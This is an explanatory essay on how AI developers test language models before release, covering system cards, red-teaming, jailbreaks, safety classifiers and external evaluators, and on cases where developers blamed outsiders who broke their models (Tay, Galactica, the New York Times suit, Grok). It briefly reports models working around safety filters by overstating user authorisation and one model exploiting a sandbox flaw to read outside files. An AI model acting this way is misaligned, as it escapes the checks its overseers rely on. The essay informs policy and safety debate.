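# Testing AI models before release, and who answers when outsiders break them

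## What does it mean to test a language model before release?

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and increasingly operates other software, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Its developers do not write its behaviour line by line, so they have to find out what it will do by trying it rather than by reading its code. Pre-release testing is the part of this work done before people outside the company can use the model. Testers check the model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, which are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules meant to stop it from giving harmful help.

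Some of this testing works like a school exam, with fixed questions and a score. Some of it is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The name comes from Cold War war games, in which American players took the Soviet side as the red team and fought a blue team that represented American forces. People in computer security borrowed the term for specialists whom a company pays to break into its own networks, and AI developers took it from there. A red team that attacks a language model is often looking for a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker doesn't have to find a new one for each request.

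### One model, from training to launch

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a system card of more than 200 pages. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers most of this model's path from training to launch.

Anthropic first trained the model on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It then trained the model further, in a stage called post-training, to make it an assistant whose values match a document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. The model's knowledge stops in June 2026, at most three months before the public launch, so Anthropic had to complete the remaining training and every test of the finished model in that time.

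During training, Anthropic saved copies of the model, called snapshots, and kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Most results in the card come from the final snapshots, but outside testers also worked with other versions, some trained to avoid harmful answers and some not.

Companies often let their own staff use a model before releasing it to the public. This internal deployment is also a kind of test, because the company can monitor the model while employees give it real work. Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases in which a new model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic said these made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

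Internal use carries risks too, and at least one developer now tests a model before its own staff can use it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass behavioural tests before any internal use. Use was then restricted for a period, with monitoring that alerts a human who can stop the work.

The last step before launch is to judge the model's risks from its test results, which help determine how much protection it needs. Anthropic compares the results with thresholds set in advance in its Responsible Scaling Policy. For chemical and biological weapons, a model crosses the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Fable 5.1 fell between the two, and launched it with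 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5.

### Who does the testing, and for how long

Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house. It also hires people through data-work platforms, whose work includes adversarial testing. Developers bring in specialists as well. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, which builds automated attack tools, to test whether malicious instructions planted in outside content could hijack the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 on real work and sent in feedback before its release.

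An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models by agreement. One of the best known is METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do without human help. For Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards), METR (2026) examined how well the model could do AI research. METR had access for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own, but its main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

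OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, 22 days after the biosecurity organisation SecureBio first got access to it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates that access to 26 October and the delivery of preliminary findings to 30 October. OpenAI sent updated launch candidates on 6 November, and SecureBio submitted its final report a week later, on 13 November. Other evaluators work earlier and on less finished models. The observations that METR (2026) contributed to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 dated from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November.

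Governments also have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. AISI tests for dangerous abilities and also for alignment, which is whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend. OpenAI had both AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, examine the alignment of GPT-6 Astra. These tests need the developer's agreement. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations.

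All these testers are supposed to be chosen for the work and to use a controlled test environment, with limited access and record-keeping, that is closed off from the public and outside systems. This isolation can fail. While one of Anthropic's external partners was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment it was running in, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

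### What a model can do, and what its safeguards stop

A tester may want to know what the model can do, or what it will do when a member of the public asks. These questions need different experiments, often on different versions of the same model, and you can infer little about one from the results of the other.

Testers remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, because a model may refuse questions it could answer correctly. SecureBio therefore tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological filters and excluded refused questions from the score. That version scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work with viruses, compared with 21.6% for the human experts who set the baseline.

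AISI did the same for hacking when it tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. Both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, found a way through. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that these results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public use.

To find out what the safeguards stop, testers put them back, and then it matters which ones. There are usually at least two layers. The developer trains the model itself to refuse, and it also runs separate programs, called classifiers, that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. SecureBio tested the layers apart. Its task was to help someone evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders for dangerous sequences:

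| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

The second row was the surprise, because earlier pre-release OpenAI models had refused every such request without help from classifiers, and this one hardly ever did. SecureBio reported the problem and OpenAI sent a corrected version. A tester with access only to the finished product would have seen a perfect score both before and after the fix, because the classifiers were blocking everything. The model's failure to refuse would have mattered once somebody found a jailbreak for the classifiers, or once OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer.

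Test results can also overstate how vulnerable a product is. OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the product, so an attack that succeeds in those tests might fail against ChatGPT.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 inconsistently, as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1 in another. The second description fits the product customers get. The version with no safeguards is the helpful-only one, which Anthropic does not sell.

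Tests of capabilities and tests of safeguards also differ in how much a good result proves. A model that breaks into a network during a test is capable of doing so, whatever later tests show, but safeguards that hold during a test have only been shown to withstand the attacks that somebody tried. Anthropic kept its claim about Fable 5.1 suitably narrow, stating that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Most readers will find that reassuring, but an outsider could overturn that reassurance with a single working example.

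### What ends up in the system card

The card usually appears on launch day. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 17 November. The card covers the model's training, its use inside the company, its biological, chemical and hacking abilities, its capacity to speed up AI research, and the safeguards against each danger. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 covers similar topics and adds a long chapter on the model's welfare.

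Developers do include unwelcome results in these documents. Anthropic reported that its new model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors did. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak in some respects and that the company had adjusted the model's refusals in response. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a close reading of the card, credited OpenAI with reporting this plainly and considered the problem partly mitigated.

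A system card is a company's account of its own product, and the company decides which tests to describe and how. Even outside contributions go through the company. METR drafted the summary of its work on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic then had the opportunity to review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version.

The card may also change after publication. OpenAI published the one for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and amended it on three separate days by the end of the month. After launch day, OpenAI corrected scores on a health test it had misconfigured. In a separate change, it expanded on the limits of the alignment tests, admitting that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

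### Forms of release

"Release" covers several arrangements, and they differ in what a developer can do once something goes wrong.

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and people reach it over the internet. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the usual channels: the company's chat product, its coding tool Codex, and an interface (the API) through which other companies' software can send requests. Because every request passes through its servers, the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given.

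A developer can also restrict hosted access to chosen partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company began releasing GPT-5.6 in June 2026 with a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. Anthropic restricts access on a standing basis. Fable and Mythos are one model under two names. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical or security work must apply and pass a check.

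The third form is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the classifiers on the developer's servers, and a user with some skill can train the model to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot delete other people's copies. Meta took down the public demo of its science model Galactica within days of launching it in November 2022, but it could not have removed copies from other people's computers. If testers miss a flaw, the developer may be able to fix it soon in a hosted model but cannot remove it from copies of the weights that people already have.

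### Two disputes

People who agree on all of the above still disagree about whether testing must come before release. Some argue that a developer should show that a model is acceptably safe before the public uses it. Others argue that no laboratory can anticipate what millions of users will try, so they favor iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and correcting them based on what public use reveals. Much depends on how bad the first failure could be and whether the developer can still correct anything afterwards.

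The other dispute is over who is responsible when outsiders find weaknesses that the tests missed. An outside researcher tests a model without an agreement with its developer, usually through ordinary public access. If such a researcher publishes a jailbreak and a stranger uses it to do harm, responsibility could fall on the developer that released the model, the chosen testers who overlooked the weakness, the researcher who made it public, the stranger who used it, or the state, which may or may not have set rules for such cases. Some developers have blamed the researcher. Whether that is fair depends a good deal on whether the researcher created a danger or found one that the developer had already released.

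## When have developers blamed the people who broke their models?

### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to talk with Americans aged 18 to 24 and learn from what they wrote. Microsoft had tested the bot first. Peter Lee, its head of research, said in a statement preserved in the AI Incident Database that the team had added filtering, run "extensive user studies with diverse user groups", and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. The team then wanted more people to talk to Tay because it expected the bot to improve with use.

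Within a day, users had got Tay to produce Holocaust denial and racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft's Peter Lee said the company was "deeply sorry", according to BBC's *Tay*, and attributed the failure to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He also said Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility, which people tend to forget when they quote the line about the attack.

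Microsoft did not say what the vulnerability was. Some of the worst posts came from users who asked Tay to repeat what they had typed, but others were the bot's own, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) pointed out. Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph, quoted in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, predicted that Microsoft would present Tay as a well-meaning experiment and start a debate about hateful Twitter users. By then the bot had tweeted more than 96,000 times. Microsoft kept it off Twitter and continued its chatbot research.

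### Galactica

Meta released Galactica on 15 November 2022, with a website where anyone could try it. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes training the model on 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes, along with encyclopedias, computer code and data on molecules and proteins. Science now produces far more than anyone can read, and the paper argues that a model trained on the literature could find hidden connections between studies and write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further on Twitter, writing that a user could type in some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

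The team had tested the model at length, but mostly for its capabilities. For safety, it ran standard benchmarks for stereotypes, toxic language and truthfulness. Galactica scored as less biased and less toxic than the older models in the comparison. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects, the largest version got 26% right, against 21% for OPT, an earlier Meta model. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that this was low. They also wrote that some way of verifying a model's output was "critical for production applications", and listed it under future work. None of the safety benchmarks covered the website's advertised use, which was to ask for an article and read it.

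A year later, Ross Taylor, the first author, said more bluntly that an overstretched team of eight had released a "demo of a base model without checks", in remarks that Willison (2023) reposted. (A base model has not yet had any post-training.) The team had put four disclaimers about invented content on the site and trusted people to take the demo in good faith.

Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote in a thread that Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* described. The model cited papers that did not exist and credited them to real scientists. Black feared "an era of deep scientific fakes". Two researchers also tried it on their own fields and reported in The Conversation's *The Galactica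 AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that it used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, for instance by mixing up related algorithms. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of an automatic filter.

MIT Technology Review reported that Galactica would write a history of bears in space as readily as an article on protein complexes. The statistician Andrew Gelman reprinted much of that report in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), a post on his blog, *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*. The protein article is the bigger worry because a reader who needs it is unlikely to spot the mistakes.

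Meta took the demo down on 17 November, its third day online. The official statement thanked people for their feedback, but LeCun said, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also linked approvingly to a post telling Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, that people like him had "abused the model and misrepresented it".

LeCun gave a fuller defence in the comments under Gelman's post. He wrote that Galactica was a research project and worked like a "super predictive keyboard" for people writing papers. He said many critics had given it prompts such as "the benefits of antisemitism" or "eating crushed glass" and then announced that it would destroy society, which he compared to banning kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. He also said that most critics had never tried it, and that the builders themselves, distraught at the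 reaction, had decided to withdraw the demo.

Some of this is fair, and accusations of ill intent against the research team seem to have been common. But LeCun had said Galactica would produce a paper with "everything" from a line of text, which a predictive keyboard doesn't do, so critics who judged it as a paper-writer were taking him at his word. When a writer for The Next Web complained of harmful outputs (*Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, 2022), LeCun told him to read the paper's section on toxicity and bias, which includes the 26% score for truthfulness.

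Gelman replied that Meta had chosen to remove the demo, so it made no sense to hold Marcus responsible. He also argued that a prompt about eating glass was a perfectly good use of the demo, because LeCun had said it existed so that people could "try it out, find weaknesses, and give feedback". Gelman liked the program and wanted it back online.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, defended the researchers behind Galactica, though he is sometimes counted as a defender of the model itself. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Ng (2022) praised their technical work and asked for less vitriol, but he would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo's release, perhaps through limited-access trials.

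When Meta released Llama, its next model after Galactica, in February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get access. LeCun gave the "vitriol" over Galactica as the reason. Someone leaked the weights within about a week. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (*What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023) that Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect of Galactica, and that it had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use with its models.

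### ChatGPT and The New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for a year. The newspaper accused them of copying millions of its articles, and attached outputs in which GPT-4 had reproduced Times stories almost word for word. It is hard to tell how carefully OpenAI had checked for this before release, but it added its filter against such copying after the public already had the product. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported a court order for 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed the filter.

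In February 2024, OpenAI responded to the New York Times's lawsuit by claiming that "the Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to the filing, quoted at length in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had exploited a bug, using deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. OpenAI also argued, in a passage quoted in TorrentFreak's *OpenAI* (2024), that nobody could get ChatGPT to serve up Times articles at will in ordinary use. It acknowledged the bug and said it had committed to fixing it.

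OpenAI said the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT, but it did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). The Times answered that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. Some commentators still sided with OpenAI. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *OpenAI's Motion To Dismiss Highlights Just How Weak NYT's Copyright Case* (2024) that he had thought the lawsuit silly from the start, and that OpenAI's filing confirmed his view.

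The judge, Sidney Stein, let key claims go ahead in April 2025, relying partly on the publishers' many examples of allegedly infringing outputs, as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported. The Times and the other publishers suing OpenAI then asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, in part to rebut OpenAI's accusation of hacking, according to Reuters' *OpenAI loses fight to keep ChatGPT logs secret in copyright case* (2025). OpenAI offered to search the logs itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Stein upheld an order for all 20 million, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported.

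That produced the best numbers anyone has on a dispute of this kind, though most of them come from one side. In OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, the company reported that its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations. The same expert then tested the models directly:

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
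| Search of real conversations | 20 million chats | 24 verbatim copies |
| Prompts about randomly chosen works | 710 works, over 68,000 outputs | No copying |
| Adversarial prompts | 19 works, over 9,400 prompts | On average 2.3% of each work's content |

Experts for some of the publishers tried much harder, using more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't reach. OpenAI says they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works those publishers had listed, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each.

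The publishers dispute the sample of conversations. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, some after a court order to preserve them, and had replaced millions of the logs the publishers had requested with others. They also said OpenAI had hidden its ability to search the logs, and asked the court to bar it from relying on the sample for any purpose. OpenAI used the figure of 24 again in an October brief, which PayAuthors summarised in *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Both sides were still waiting for a ruling on the main claims at the start of November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

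### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. In May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok talk about "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to alter Grok's instructions without review. Another change went live in July. When xAI later explained this change, it did not describe any testing beforehand. On 8 July, users saw Grok praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler".

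Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. On 12 July xAI apologised and took more of the blame. It said that an update had made Grok liable, for 16 hours, to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI had traced this to particular instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The historian Angus Johnston objected that this account still blamed users too much, because in one of the most widely shared exchanges Grok had introduced antisemitism into a thread that had contained nothing bigoted. xAI removed the instructions and said it would publish the new ones.

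### People who deserved the blame

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group of unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had collected customers' login credentials from public sources and used them to enter its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. It also alleged that they had bypassed the safeguards on image generation and sold that access to others, with instructions for making harmful images. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that the group's customers had made sexual images of celebrities.

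If the allegations are true, the group is hard to defend, because it was running a business on other people's accounts and had no intention of telling Microsoft about the weakness. Microsoft still had to fix that weakness, and it said it had strengthened its safeguards, but it could blame the group without claiming that the safeguards had worked.

### Four defences and what would settle them

Developers in these cases have repeatedly argued that the prompts were hostile, that the failure is rare, that the tester broke the rules, or that no real user came to harm. These are mostly factual claims that evidence could settle.

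If hostile prompts are to blame for a failure, it should go away when someone makes the same kind of request in an ordinary way. But Galactica gave confident errors when Black and the two researchers in The Conversation asked it about science, which was what it was for. LeCun's defence applies to the crushed glass but not to the invented papers. Tay is a mixed case because users dictated some of its posts but not others, and we would need the full logs to know the proportions. If Johnston described the exchange correctly, hostile prompts can't explain Grok's failure either, and xAI's own diagnosis pointed to Grok's instructions.

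OpenAI comes out best on this test. Its expert asked the model about articles without trying to trick it and found no copying in 68,000 outputs, which supports the claim that ordinary readers don't run into the problem. How much this helps OpenAI depends on what the Times was trying to prove. Ordinary prompts are the right way to test whether people use ChatGPT as a free substitute for the newspaper, and OpenAI did well with them. But a single long passage, however many attempts it took to get, is enough to prove that the model retains copied text and can reproduce it.

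To call a failure rare, a developer needs to count both failures and uses in a sample that its critics have no good reason to distrust. Nobody produced such counts for Galactica. One commenter on Gelman's blog posted an unedited Galactica article on a technical topic that reads quite sensibly, and Pineau said that the model invented less than its rivals, but readers can't tell from either how often it would have misled a scientist. xAI's figure of 16 hours measures how long the fault lasted, not how many replies it spoiled.

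OpenAI has a count of 24 verbatim copies in 20 million conversations, a rare event at about one in 830,000. But OpenAI says it has over a billion users, and if each had a single conversation, that rate would produce about 1,200 copies. The longest passages that the brief mentions are 29 and 43 words, so most of these copies would be short. The bigger problem is that the sample is disputed. If OpenAI deleted or swapped logs in a way that removed copies, the true rate is higher by an unknown amount. Conversations from after OpenAI installed its filter also can't show how often the model copied before.

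The "tens of thousands of attempts" are weaker evidence of rarity than they sound, because that is how many it took to find prompts that worked. Once someone publishes such a prompt, the next person may need only one attempt.

Whether a tester broke the rules should be the easiest thing to establish, since it takes only the rule as it stood at the time and a record of what the tester did. If Microsoft's allegations hold up, the people it accused of stealing credentials clearly broke its rules. Meta had no such rule and had encouraged everyone to try the demo. Microsoft described an "attack" on Tay, but it had put the bot on Twitter so that strangers would talk to it. OpenAI cited its terms of use, which the Times may well have breached. In October 2026, Anthropic also complained of rule-breaking by Cathedral, a security startup whose AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems.

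Even if a tester did breach the developer's terms, that has no bearing on whether the model has the flaw. OpenAI asserted in a single passage of its filing that the Times had violated its terms and that there was a bug to fix, and both may be true.

The last question is whether the models caused harm. Evidence would include complaints, identifiable victims or a measurable loss, but someone has to look for it. Tay and Grok clearly did cause harm, because their posts were public and the people they insulted could read them. According to Ng, LeCun argued more generally that people had worried about the misuse of language models and it largely hadn't happened. That may have been true in 2022, but Meta took Galactica's demo down after three days, too soon for fake papers to reach a journal, let alone for anyone to trace them back to the model.

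OpenAI again has stronger evidence. Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired, compared individual users' visits to the publishers' websites before and after they started using ChatGPT and found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his work without offering their own analysis. The Times has also reached record subscriber numbers, but that is weaker evidence than Goldfarb's comparison, because a newspaper can grow and still lose readers it would otherwise have had. His comparison only addresses harm to the publishers' traffic, however, and copyright holders say they have also lost licensing fees.

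An outsider with an account and some patience can test a developer's claim that a model failed only because of hostile prompts. Outsiders can't alone check claims about how rare or harmful the failures are, because the developer holds the usage logs. The one time outsiders got a large sample of those logs, it took a lawsuit and about two years of argument, and they still don't trust the sample.

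## Should a model be tested before release, or released so that use can test it?

Meta released Galactica to everyone at once and took it down on the third day. Meta probably should have tested it properly first, but it also probably learned more from three days of public use than from its benchmarks. People disagree about who should bear the harm when a model's faults are discovered in public, and whether a few more weeks of testing would have revealed Galactica's faults with less harm.

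Few people defend either extreme. Developers who believe in iterative deployment still test their models before release, and people who want more testing accept that it will miss some problems. They disagree about how much evidence a developer needs before releasing a model, and about who has to produce it.

### The case for testing first

Fixing a model after release cannot undo some harms, because someone who has already obtained instructions for a weapon still has them. This mattered less when chatbots could do little worse than insult people. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If the safeguards on such a model fail, an intruder could be inside a hospital's network before anyone at OpenAI notices.

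Testing a model through public release also raises the question of consent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" in an interview for *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). The terms of service that a developer might cite in reply cover, at best, the users who accepted them. The hospital in the example and its patients may never have opened an account.

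The developer earns money from the day of release, while much of the harm falls on other people. A company that judges its own readiness therefore has a reason to judge itself ready early, even if everyone involved is honest. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, worried on X that the company seemed to want overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would act on a concern, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". People who want testing first would put the burden of proof on the developer instead. Where the burden falls matters most when nobody knows whether a model is safe, because they would hold the model back and their opponents would release it.

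### The case for learning from use

OpenAI has made the fullest case for releasing models so that use can test them. It once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, to arrive in a single jump. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, which appeared by early March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing models along the way, it argued, lets the company learn how people use and misuse them, gives society time to adapt, and brings people the benefits sooner.

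The best evidence for the first reason is a few years old. OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, having prepared mainly for political disinformation. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had since stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model, often for things it had not expected or had expected to be rare, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's output because human propagandists had written long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the cap made little difference to rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater danger. These are a company's claims about its own product, but it had no obvious reason to invent its mistake about output length.

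OpenAI renewed the argument in July 2026, after a model built to work unattended for long periods misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so testing needs to be combined with limited, monitored release and the ability to withdraw a model.

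I would accept the part about tests, but only the company's own staff were using the model.

The episode is therefore weak evidence for releasing a model so that the public can test it. If anything, it suggests that a company can learn much of what public use would reveal before it releases the model.

The second reason, time to adapt, is harder to check. Teachers and banks plausibly coped better with the models of 2026 because they had already encountered those of 2023, but nobody can know how they would have coped without the earlier releases. The argument also depends on small changes between releases. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. OpenAI itself concedes some of this, describing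 lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

The benefits of early release now include defence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the best argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that the world needs them to protect against other AI (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A delay can therefore have victims too, such as a company whose security staff would have found a hole with the new model before a criminal found it with an old one. Nobody will be able to name those victims, so they are easy to overlook. Pachocki added that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. He also argued in the same essay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed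 for much longer. OpenAI published the essay three days after launching GPT-6 Astra.

### GPT-2

OpenAI tried the cautious approach in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the full model and publish one less than a tenth of its size, because people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse and phishing.

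Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI shared the bigger versions with selected partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the project, explains that the gaps gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version then available, could still change its plan to release the largest one.

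Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda, using four ideologies as examples. In a survey by another partner, a team at Cornell, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But it had been publishing weights, which people run on their own machines, so it had little way of seeing misuse. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

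Many researchers thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the gradual release as practice, saying that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

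By 2025, OpenAI was describing its handling of the release as "outsized caution" that came from its old belief that AI would advance in a sudden jump. Brundage, who had worked on the release, denied that this belief had motivated it. He saw the release as an early case of iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step.

A year without reported misuse can't settle this, because it could mean that the caution worked, that nobody saw the misuse, or that the model was too weak to be worth misusing. The last is most likely, since a nearly as convincing version had been public since August and no flood of propaganda had followed. Nobody knew that in February, so it doesn't make the decision a mistake. The delay also did little harm, because the public had smaller versions in the meantime and went without only the largest for nine months. Even that version could write only a few coherent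 paragraphs before drifting into nonsense.

### Drugs and aircraft

Chaudhry also said that no other industry would be allowed to do what OpenAI does. The software industry is a counterexample, since it ships products with faults and patches them later, mostly without asking anyone's permission. Medicine and aviation support his argument better.

A drug company tests a new medicine on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then usually thousands, all of whom must consent. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell it. An aircraft maker must likewise satisfy a regulator before passengers board. In both industries the maker carries the burden of proof and someone else makes the final decision, and critics of AI developers want the same for AI. But medicine also learns from use, which people who cite it against iterative deployment tend to forget. A trial with a few thousand patients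 will usually miss a side effect that occurs in one person in fifty thousand, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when final approval is less independent than it looks. The US aviation regulator certified the plane in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, before regulators grounded the fleet.

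Language models differ from drugs and planes in ways that weaken the comparison. A regulator approves a drug for a particular condition, but people use a language model for whatever occurs to them. Some users also try to make a model do things its developer forbade, which patients don't do with pills. Drug trials take years, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under eleven weeks, so by the time a trial that long ended, nobody would still be using the model it tested. A hosted model is also easier to correct than a drug or a plane, because the developer can change every customer's copy at once.

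Engineers can predict a good deal about a new aircraft from its parts, and they can write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as something to build towards, and warns that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This is a fair description of the difficulty, but understanding a machine less well than an aircraft is no reason to check it less.

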